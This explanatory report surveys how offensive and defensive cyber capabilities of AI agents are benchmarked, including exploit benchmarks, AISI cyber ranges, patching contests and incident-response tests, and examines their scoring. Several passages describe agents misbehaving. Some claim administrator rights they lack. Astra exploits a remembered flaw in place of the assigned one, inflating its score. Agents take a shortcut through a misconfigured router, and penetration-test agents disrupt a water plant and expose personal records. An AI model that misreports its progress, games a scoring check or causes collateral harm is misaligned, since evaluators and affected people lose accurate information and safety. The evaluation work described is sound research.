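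noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a press account, puts GPT-6 Astra at 42.4% on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3%. OpenAI's system card confirms that Astra did better. However, OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and capped tokens instead of time, so these scores aren't comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 out of 898.

### ExploitBench: sixteen marks for each flaw

Lee and Brumley built a benchmark of 41 flaws in V8 to find out where agents get stuck. For each flaw, the agent gets the source code, a description and the official fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. V8's usual defences stay on. The grader gives up to 16 separate marks instead of a single verdict, for steps ranging from running the repaired lines of code to running the agent's own code.

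The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs. V8 has an internal sandbox meant to contain damage, so control inside it is much less useful to an attacker than control beyond it.

| Model (May 2026) | Ran the relevant code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
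| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that measured only triggering would have put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27 and missed the far larger difference in what the two could do with a flaw. GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code when it used OpenAI's Codex scaffold, but that hardly closes the gap. The first column is of little use because an agent that has the fix can see which lines to target.

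By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had scored 100%, as the press reported and its system card confirms, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI gives a flaw full marks if the agent runs its own code in any of five attempts. Otherwise, the flaw earns the share of the 16 marks that the attempts reached between them. A score of 100% therefore means that Astra ran its own code in all 41 tasks. The 78.5% that noze reports for GPT-5.6 Sol is secondhand and includes partial credit, so it is not the percentage of flaws that Sol exploited.

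OpenAI suspects that Astra's score is inflated, since the model may have learned about these flaws in training. It therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra ran its own code much more often than Sol on this set. The press account gives the rates as 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol.

The fall from 100% to 39% cannot be attributed to memory alone. Neither 39.0% nor 11.5% corresponds to a whole number of flaws out of 20, so they are probably averages over many attempts, whereas the 100% is a best-of-five score. The newer flaws may also be harder. The fresh set is still the better guide for comparing the two models.

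### A crash through the wrong flaw

Suppose an agent is working on a known flaw in how a program reads pictures. It finds an input that crashes the program through an unrelated flaw in how the program reads captions. The official fix for the picture flaw doesn't fix the caption flaw. The table shows what the agent would score for the crash and for turning the caption flaw into a complete attack. For CVE-Bench, the program is a website.

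| Benchmark | Crash only | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Fails | Not tested |
| CVE-Bench | Succeeds if the site goes offline | Succeeds |
| ExploitGym | Fails | Captures the flag, but the judge should reject it |
| ExploitBench | Earns a mark if the sanitizer reports an error | Earns full marks |

CyberGym counts an attempt as a failure if the agent's input also crashes the patched version of the software. In the original tests, agents produced 759 such inputs. Thirty-five of them still crashed the latest version, and Wang and colleagues traced these to nine flaws that nobody had reported.

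CVE-Bench gives credit most freely, because its grader checks what happened to the site, not which flaw caused it. ExploitBench is less consistent. Two of its three marks for triggering require the old and repaired versions to behave differently, so the caption flaw would not earn them, because it would affect both versions in the same way. The third mark requires only a sanitizer report from the old version. At higher levels, the grader tests whether the agent has control, regardless of which flaw provided it.

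Lee and Brumley argue that their checks need no separate test of whether the agent used the intended flaw. Astra's results on ExploitBench count against that. In the run described earlier, the model gave up on the assigned flaw and recalled another, which OpenAI cites as a reason to think the score is inflated. An old version of V8 may contain several published flaws, and an agent that remembers any one of them could use it instead of the assigned flaw.

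OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 browser-engine flaws, could not reliably trace a crash to its cause. It therefore had an agent repair the intended files and check whether the submitted input still worked. This tests the cause more directly than having a judge read the trajectory, but it still relies on an agent to make the right repair.

ExploitGym's strict rule suits a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. An attacker doesn't care which flaw works, so the 226 flags are at least as informative about the threat as the 157 accepted exploits. Publishing both numbers, as Wang and colleagues did, is the best solution.

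### Flaws that nobody has reported

Tests on current software have no intended flaw or answer key. In FrontierCyber, the set of 226 challenges on which Irregular tested Astra, the agent gets off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that testers can verify, and any way of achieving it counts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty.

| Level | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
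|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra clearly improved on Sol, but the difficulty levels are questionable. Irregular assigned them by predicted difficulty, but Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol's score rose slightly from Easy to Hard. The Elite result is also weak evidence because there are only seven Elite challenges. An agent with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

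An agent can sometimes solve a challenge by using a known flaw in a realistic configuration, so a solved challenge doesn't necessarily mean it has found a zero-day. Experts have to determine whether the flaw is new, whether it affects the current release, and what an attacker would gain from it. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for the test. An attacker would normally need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. On a mobile phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. A sanitizer would have missed this flaw because it looks for memory errors.

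Experts can also notice when a test target is easier to attack than the real software. In one of OpenAI's own trials, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, and OpenAI's experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They told Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

Evaluators also need to count flaws carefully, since several crashes can share one cause. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on 431 open-source projects without describing any flaws, GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 separate zero-days. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and found seven zero-days. The results can't give a success rate for discovery because nobody knows how many flaws either model missed, but they can show which model finds more on the same targets with the same budget.

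Outsiders can rarely check such findings at first, because testers withhold the details while the software remains vulnerable. The best independent evidence comes later, when maintainers accept a report and fix the flaw. By the time of writing, maintainers had patched 10 of the 34 zero-days that Wang and colleagues reported from their CyberGym work.

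## Cyber ranges and multi-step attacks

A working exploit usually gives an intruder access to one program or machine, but the intruder's target is often several machines away. Cyber ranges test whether an agent can reach that target. AISI's ranges are simulated networks in which experts have arranged machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain. The agent starts with a connection to the network.

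### How a range differs from a CTF

The invented parcel company, with its web server and database machine, was a small cyber range. The agent had to read the password on the web server before it could log in to the database machine. An agent that can't get past one step in a range can't reach the later steps in the chain, whereas an agent that fails one puzzle in a suite of CTFs starts the next one afresh.

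An agent therefore needs to be very reliable to finish a long chain. If a range has 32 steps and an agent has a 95% chance of getting past each one, it would finish only 19% of its runs. At 98% per step, it would finish 52%. Agents can usually try again after a mistake, so the per-step percentages are the chances of eventually getting past a step, not of a single command succeeding.

The agent's changes to the network also last for the whole run. If it crashes a server in the first hour, the server may still be down in the fifth. A password it finds early may become useful only much later, so the agent has to keep track of both what it has done and what it has found. A scaffold with a memory as short as Cybench's would lose an early password unless the agent had written it down.

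Some tests have only some features of a cyber range. A DeepRed task requires a multi-stage attack to reach the flag, but the whole attack takes place on one machine. The 40 targets in CTFExplorer are separate challenges, so solving one doesn't give access to another. Neither tests whether an agent can use one machine to reach the next, which is the main thing ranges are built to test.

### Building a range and scoring a run

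The builder of a typical range first decides how an attacker could get from the starting point to the goal, then puts a flaw or an insecure setting at each stage and surrounds the route with ordinary machines and accounts. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), a sales document from a US security company, advertises ranges with "known completion paths". AISI credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges used in its main paper on multi-step attacks.

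When the attack path is known, evaluators can follow it from start to finish to confirm that every step works. This matters because a broken step halfway along would give every model a low score. Checking for shortcuts is harder, since nobody can list every route through a large network. Each run also needs a fresh copy of the network, or one agent could use access that another had opened.

The planned steps then serve as milestones. A run's score is the number of steps the agent completed, and a model's score is the average over its runs. The tester needs evidence from the network to award a milestone, because an agent may report that it has administrator rights when it doesn't. *The Offensive Frontier*, by the US consultancy Booz Allen, describes scoring from network traffic and machine logs and ignoring the model's own report.

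Booz Allen also defines its milestones differently, counting how many general stages of an intrusion the model gets through by any route. This handles unexpected routes better than a list of planned steps does, but it is coarser, because two agents could stop at opposite ends of the same long stage and get the same score.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In March 2026, AISI published *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack mentioned earlier, runs from reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Each run had a budget of between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

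With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The improvement was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. The extra steps required more money but no more skill from the person running the agent.

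The best single run in the paper reached 22 of the 32 steps. A month later, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI then received a newer version, which completed it in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, which AISI took as a sign that the progress was not confined to one family of models.

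Ten runs are too few to rank these models with much confidence. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 runs, which is some further evidence that it was better.

Progress on Cooling Tower had been slow until then. In the March paper, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the part of the range with ordinary office computers, so the test had hardly measured its industrial skills.

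A later trial in the United States suggests that AISI was right to be careful. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. The operators gave the models the network address ranges they could target but no engineering documents. Across a series of tests, the models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives, pausing for human approval before any physical action. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own communication protocols.

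Booz Allen's trial shows that industrial equipment need not be the hard part of an industrial attack. Its result of eight out of eight, compared with three out of ten on Cooling Tower, doesn't mean that its network was easier. The trial took place months later, and meeting eight objectives over several tests is different from completing seven dependent steps in a single run.

By July 2026, The Last Ones had little room left to measure further progress. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation.

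### Fourteen hours or twenty

AISI estimated in its March paper that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 14 hours. Its April post on Mythos Preview raised the estimate to 20 hours without giving a reason. The post refers readers to the March paper for a description of the range, so the network was probably the same.

AISI's wording suggests that both numbers are estimates rather than timings of someone carrying out the full attack. A difference of six hours is not surprising for a task this long. The later figure is better to quote for the whole range, with a note that AISI's estimates have varied by about 40%.

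The 14-hour figure is still needed to interpret AISI's calculation that the best run in the March paper, which reached 22 steps, had done about 6 of the 14 hours' work. Dividing those 6 hours by the newer total of 20 would be a mistake, because some of the extra time may belong to the early steps, in which case the 6 would have to rise too.

### What a step count hides

The March estimate also shows how unequal the steps are. A run that completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%) had done only 43% of the estimated work. On average, those 22 steps would take an expert about 16 minutes each, and the remaining ten about 48 minutes each. A model that improves from 5 steps to 10 has therefore probably gained much less than one that improves from 22 to 27, although the score rises by the same amount. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for an AI system, but it suggests that steps shouldn't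 be treated as equal units of skill.

An average can also hide where individual runs stopped. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs. Three of those runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, and perhaps none of the ten ended near step 22.

If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that finished three runs in ten would get past each step about 96% of the time, and its failed runs would end after 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's seven failed runs got much further, which suggests that the range may have a bottleneck, a step much harder than those around it, somewhere in its second half. But seven runs are too few to confirm this, and some may have ended because they used up their 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

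If a particular step was stopping the agent, a small improvement in one skill could turn many failures into complete attacks, and the average would jump. Cooling Tower may have been an example, since the office-type computers near the start kept the first version of Mythos Preview from attempting the rest. If the agent ran out of tokens instead, anyone with a larger budget could get further with the same model. The average can't distinguish these two cases, but a chart showing how many runs passed each step and how each run ended would help.

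Unintended routes make step counts hard to interpret. An agent that bypasses steps 10 to 20 reaches step 21 without showing any of the skills those steps were meant to test. Giving it credit for the skipped steps overstates what it did, but withholding credit may give a successful attacker a mediocre score. Testers can avoid part of this problem by reporting whether the agent reached the goal separately from how many steps it completed. The shortcut may even be the most important finding for a defender, unless it is an artifact of the simulation that wouldn't exist in a real network.

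### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's newest range, has no planned route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by AISI on December 1, describes it as the institute's hardest range to date. AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, helped review the design.

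Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research systems. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks. Each forest is administered separately, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine) runs automatically.

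The agent starts on its own machine, with a network connection but no login details for the company's systems. It is told, without hints, to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password in the research domain. The hash would give it control of the Windows machines there.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
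| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run is missing because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended it early, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve the range.

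A perfect record over 12 runs is strong evidence of reliability, though an agent with a true success rate of 78% would still produce one about one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did worse. It could almost finish The Last Ones but came nowhere near a comparable result here. Because this test has no planned steps, there is no ready-made way to measure how far Sol got, and "never solved" could describe an agent that was stuck from the start or one that fell just short.

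AISI reports that the successful agents behaved in ways it had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI takes this as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The design of the range must also explain some of this behavior, because an agent has little reason to do original research on a network whose builders left a flaw at every stage.

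#### The starting position

The most serious caveat is that a mistake in the router's settings let the agents disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. AISI had intended them to take over the outward-facing machines first. Instead, they could reach protected internal services directly, although they still had no login details. AISI says the agents in effect started from "assumed compromise", the position of an attacker who has already got in. The results are therefore good evidence of what these models can do inside such a network, but not of whether they could get into it.

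Sol presumably had the same advantage from the mistake, so it doesn't explain why the Astra models did better. The mistake shows the weakness of validation by expert review. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC had examined the design without finding a complete route to the goal, and that AISI's own review missed the router error. Diario TI got the NCSC finding at second hand. A successful walkthrough proves that a range with a planted route can be solved, but no walkthrough can prove that a range has no easy route, and here the agents found an opening before the reviewers did. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test agents starting from both outside and inside the network.

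#### The other caveats

AISI had switched off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well on virtual machines. These included Credential Guard, which shields stored login details from attackers. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Diario TI dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to November 10–13, so the systems were at least ten weeks out of date. These gaps help explain why the result differs from that of Irregular, whose tests of GPT-6 Astra produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Networks described as "hardened" can have different protections, so a result on one shouldn't be applied to another without a list of what was switched on.

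The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises. Most organisations now use cloud services to manage accounts, and AISI acknowledges that a network without them is unusual. The network also had no real users and no leftovers from older systems. This could make it harder to attack, because attackers often get in through forgotten machines and careless employees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

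The goal was also narrow. Obtaining an administrator's password hash is a decisive step in many intrusions, but a thief would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out. AISI did not test those steps or measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what the public could get from them. AISI expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, so it treats them as a lower limit on capability. The agents had no internet access in any of the runs, unlike in the July 2026 exercise, where agents acted against outsiders.

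### Adding a defender

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are undefended ranges. They contain no defensive tools, and an agent faces no consequences for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. Zero Energy is a hardened range, with restricted access and automatic protections. Only an actively defended range has a person or program that detects the intrusion and responds to it.

On a range, a defender can undo hours of progress, because an agent that loses one machine also loses every route through it, so the agent has to work quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would have given a security team more than 15 hours to notice the attack. Help Net Security reports that one model in Booz Allen's laboratory plant needed only about 16 minutes to get through the outer defences and start operating in the control zone.

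Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, pointed out that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Diario TI, he believes such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if the defenders react in time. Neither claim can be tested on a range without defenders.

Irregular's tests suggest that models can get much better at completing attacks without getting much better at avoiding detection. On its CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out attack scenarios from beginning to end, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%. In Irregular's evasion tests, however, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. These evasion scores don't predict how either model would fare against live defenders, because people can investigate a faint warning and a model may behave differently once they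 start blocking its routes.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes Booz Allen's test of nine American and nine Chinese models on a defended Active Directory network. Each model had to get from first access to full control of the network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. Booz Allen deliberately gave the models no supporting software, or scaffold, and had them issue one command at a time. The ranking therefore compares bare models, and according to the headline, a cheap piece of software was enough to upset it. A scaffold may matter even more than usual against a defended network, because an agent that can't keep track of its earlier actions will struggle to work out why one of them has stopped working.

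Human defenders would make the most realistic opponents, but they are expensive, get tired, and learn from one run to the next, so later agents would face a better-prepared team than earlier ones. A fixed program treats every agent alike but is predictable. AI defenders are a compromise. Researchers tried them in 2026 in 20 experiments on two ranges, an enterprise network and a military one. The attacking agents imitated five known hacking groups, and the defending agents had standard monitoring tools and ran on two different models.

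Five groups, two networks and two defender models make 20 combinations, with one experiment for each. Twenty experiments are enough to look for broad patterns, such as one network resisting attacks better than the other, but one per combination is too few to show how reliably a particular attacker beats a particular defender. Because the result depends on chance variation in the defender's behavior as well as the attacker's, an actively defended range needs more runs than an undefended one to reach the same precision. To compare two attackers fairly, a tester would also have to run both against the same defender, with the same model version, tools and authority to shut machines down.

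## Testing agents that defend

Besides facing live attackers on a range, defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them and investigate break-ins. Repairs and investigations are harder to score than attacks. An attacker either gets the flag or doesn't, but a patch can stop one exploit and still break the program, and an investigator can spot the stolen password but miss the back door the intruder left behind.

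A successful defense is also harder to prove than a successful attack, because running an exploit proves that the attacker has the one working route it needs, but no single run can prove that a defender has left no route open.

### Three checks on a patch

A good patch stops the known exploit, keeps the software working, and removes the underlying flaw. A grader can automatically test whether the exploit fails and the software still works. Testing whether the flaw is gone is much harder, because an attacker may be able to exploit it in another way.

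The invented parcel company's upload page accepts files it should reject, including programs that the web server then runs. The tester's exploit uploads a program whose name ends in ".php". An agent patches the page to refuse any file with that ending. The exploit now fails and customers can still send delivery forms, so an automatic grader would accept the patch. But the server also runs programs with other endings, so the attacker only has to rename the file. A proper fix would accept only the document types customers need and store them where the server can't run them. Deleting the upload page would also remove the flaw, but customers could no longer send forms.

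Testers can check a patch more thoroughly by trying more exploits or having experts read it. But even professional maintainers make mistakes, and CyberGym found that some of their official fixes were incomplete. Tests of whether the software still works can also miss problems, since a patch can break a feature that nobody wrote a test for.

### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on attacking and defending the same software. It uses 25 open-source systems with 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bug bounties (rewards to outsiders who report flaws) of $10 to $30,485. Each flaw is the basis for three tasks. In Detect, the agent must find a flaw it hasn't been told about and write an exploit for it. In the other two tasks, the agent gets details of the flaw and must either exploit it (Exploit) or repair it (Patch).

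One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete other users' projects. An agent fixed it by adding a condition to one line so that users could delete only projects belonging to their own organisation. The grader restarted Lunary with the new code, tested logins, registration and project handling, and then tried to delete another user's project. The tests passed and the deletion failed, so the patch counted as a success.

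The grader normally has only one exploit per flaw. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some accepted patches may fix only part of the flaw or break something the tests don't cover.

The table compares two models, each run in a coding scaffold and in a custom scaffold based on Cybench's. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

| Model and scaffold | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
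| o3, OpenAI's Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| o3, custom | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, custom | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The balance between attack and defence in these results depends heavily on the set-up. The coding scaffolds' results alone suggest that AI favours defenders, but in the custom scaffold o3's patching score falls from 90% to 35%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes from being better at patching to being slightly better at exploiting. The coding scaffolds have tools for editing files, which help with repairs and may do little for an attack. The o3 agent in Codex also refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, which may have lowered its attack score.

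Scoring agents by bounty money gives more weight to flaws that organisations paid more to learn about. Running in Codex, o3 and the smaller o4-mini each fixed 36 of the 40 flaws, worth $14,152 and $14,422 respectively. Both totals are smaller than the largest single bounty. If the award for fixing that flaw was at least as large as the award for reporting it, neither agent fixed it, and each earned less than a third of the money available despite fixing 90% of the flaws.

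The headline total of $69,508 for patching is less useful because it adds up the earnings of eight agents working on the same flaws, so it counts some bounties several times. Bounties also depend on the payer's budget, so they are a rough guide to how much damage a flaw could do.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested patching on a larger scale. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, finding and repairing flaws in real open-source programs. The scored programs contained 63 known flaws. The organisers had written most of them for the contest, modelling them on old flaws, so that the language models couldn't recall the answers. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in language model credit.

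A correct patch earned three to six points, while an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two, because a repair saves developers more work than a bug report. Points fell by up to half as the deadline for a challenge approached.

In the 2024 semifinal, a team had to trigger a flaw before it could get credit for repairing it, which penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organisers improved their test of patches for the final by running each patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one form of the attack was more likely to fail. This works best for flaws that several teams found. If only one team triggered a flaw, a patch for it faced little more testing than it would in BountyBench. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the organisers also checked patches by hand after the competition.

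The published results differ, probably because seven flaws were dropped from the total. *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides hosted by Trail of Bits, a security company that competed, reports that the teams found 54 of 70 known flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA gives 86% and 68%, which match the same counts out of 63, the number of flaws in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. DARPA's page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but that share would be 80% (43 of 54). Both sets of figures pool all seven teams, so they don't show how well any one system did.

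The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, a release from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-sponsored the contest. The slides show that three of these patches came without a triggering input, so a maintainer has no demonstration of the flaw to run against the repaired program.

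DARPA compares the average cost of about $152 per task with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. That average covers every kind of successful submission, including a simple verdict on whether another tool's warning was real, so it is not the cost of a patch.

### Investigating a break-in

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent can do after an attack has succeeded. For each of ten compromised computers, the agent gets a copy of the disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It must report on the intrusion, the vulnerabilities and the insecure settings, and write a plan for cleaning up. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts, so the agent has to search the disk for traces of the rest.

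In one case, the attacker guesses the administrator's password, installs a program that mines cryptocurrency, and sets up three persistence mechanisms, which keep an intruder's software running after a restart or a clean-up. An agent that removes the mining program but misses one of these mechanisms has only partly succeeded, because the miner may come back.

Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints. A checkpoint is worth up to three points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence and identifying the cause) and up to two for planning (proposing a correct fix and making it complete).

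All 23 models did better at detection than at planning. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest averages, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. Agents usually proposed the obvious first step, such as deleting a malicious file, but left out follow-up work such as changing stolen passwords or checking that the company's services still ran.

The models were also better at finding what the alerts pointed to. They averaged 75.4% for detecting malicious files, processes and network addresses, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms. Both averages were far above a conventional scanner's scores of 43.6% and 2.1%.

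Opus 4.7's lead in detection depends on how its one refusal is scored. It declined to investigate one of the ten cases, and Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its detection score to 71.1%, behind seven other models. Zero seems fairer for a defender, since an organisation under attack gets no help from an agent that refuses.

Agents improved considerably when the researchers gave them a general investigation routine and report templates. GPT-5.4's planning score on the mining case rose from 26% to 83%. Some of this gain may come from writing reports that better match the checkpoints. Nobody carries out the plans, so the evaluation could miss a command that would take down a working service.

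Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) ask narrower questions in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company that uses Microsoft's cloud and collected 57 tables of its logs. Each of the 589 test questions starts from one alert and asks for a detail connected to another alert, such as an account or a network address. The agent searches the logs with database queries, using each clue to find the next.

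A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains a clue from the path to the solution, with 0.4 for the clue one step before the answer, 0.16 for the clue before that, and so on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. That average includes partial credit, so it isn't the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. The test included no models from 2026.

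In a separate experiment, GPT-4o averaged 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. Adding raw logs to the alerts lowered its score, partly because the researchers had built the questions from the alerts. If the monitoring system missed an attack, the agent would have only the raw logs, the condition in which GPT-4o scored lowest. Agents in SecRespond similarly had trouble with intrusions that raised no alert.

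### How far to trust a model as judge

Both benchmarks use language models to mark answers. In ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o compares the agent's answer with the correct one. Wu and colleagues reviewed 163 results by hand, 132 of which contained a submitted answer, and found no marking errors. They attribute this largely to the answers being short and easy to compare. A true error rate of about 2% could still produce that result by chance.

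The marking rule is more questionable. If an agent names two accounts and one is right, the answer counts as correct, because security experts told the researchers that narrowing a search to two candidates is useful. That makes sense if a person checks the answer, but if an automatic system locks both accounts, an innocent employee can't work.

SecRespond's reports are longer and need more judgement to mark, so the researchers average the scores that three models from different developers give each one. Each pair of judges gave identical scores on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. Wang and colleagues also had a security expert mark a sample covering 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' scores. The expert and the judges were within one point 98% of the time. That is a loose standard, since one point is half the planning scale, but the average difference was only 0.15 points.

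That is good enough to distinguish GPT-5.5's 36% for planning from Opus 4.7's 66%, but not to establish that Opus 4.7 is better at detection (79.0%) than Opus 4.6 (78.2%).

In both benchmarks, the judge has an answer key, because the researchers staged the attacks and know what happened. A model that can compare a report with a list of known facts may not be able to judge a report on a real break-in, when no such list is available.

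### False alarms and disruption

A success rate leaves out other errors an agent makes, such as false alarms. Suppose an agent monitors 10,000 events, ten of them malicious. It flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the harmless events. Its success rate at detecting malicious events is 90%, but about 100 of its 109 alarms are false, and the security team may soon stop reading them.

The AI Cyber Challenge penalised wrong submissions only lightly. According to Zhang and colleagues, a team lost almost none of its points on a challenge if 90% of its submissions were right, 6% if half were right, and 13% if 40% were right. These figures fit a deduction equal to the share of wrong submissions raised to the fourth power. The organisers wanted to leave room for experimentation, but a maintainer would probably want a larger penalty if half the reports they had to read were wrong.

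A defending agent can also damage the systems it is supposed to protect. Ho's Stanford course project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, measured this kind of harm in penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. Four small models each spent 30 minutes on a business website and 30 minutes on a simulated water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the system still worked for an ordinary user and, in the plant, whether chemical levels were safe.

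Ranking the models by flaws found would put the two most harmful ones first. Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten listed flaws, more than any other model, but the plant passed only 17% of the checks during Haiku's run. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found eight of the website's 11 flaws and kept the site running, but it repeatedly opened pages of personal data, exposing 21,619 records, counting repeats. Gemini Flash Lite caused no recorded disruption or data exposure but found only one flaw across both systems.

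The study ran each model only once on each system, so it can't show whether better agents generally do more harm. It is more useful as a demonstration of how to measure that harm and how a combined score can hide it. Ho calculates a risk-management score as 1/(1 + L), where L is a weighted total of harmful events. Runs with no harmful events in the published tables still scored 0.69, so L must include something the tables leave out. Claude Haiku's unsafe change to the water plant lowered the score only to 0.61. Ho chose the weights by hand and recommends calibrating them. Until someone does, the hours of downtime and the number of exposed records are more informative than the combined score.

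## Human time as a measure of difficulty

A success rate means little without some idea of how hard the tasks were. GPT-5 solved 22% of the CyberGym tasks it tried and 19 of the 30 web tasks in Bouchari and colleagues' study, a difference that reflects the tasks more than the model. To compare results across suites, including when a new suite replaces a saturated one, testers need a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models being tested.

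Most scales of task difficulty are based on human performance. According to METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, the appeal is that if an agent's level, expressed in human time, were the same on every kind of task, testers could predict how the agent would do on a new task without testing it on that task.

### Timing people

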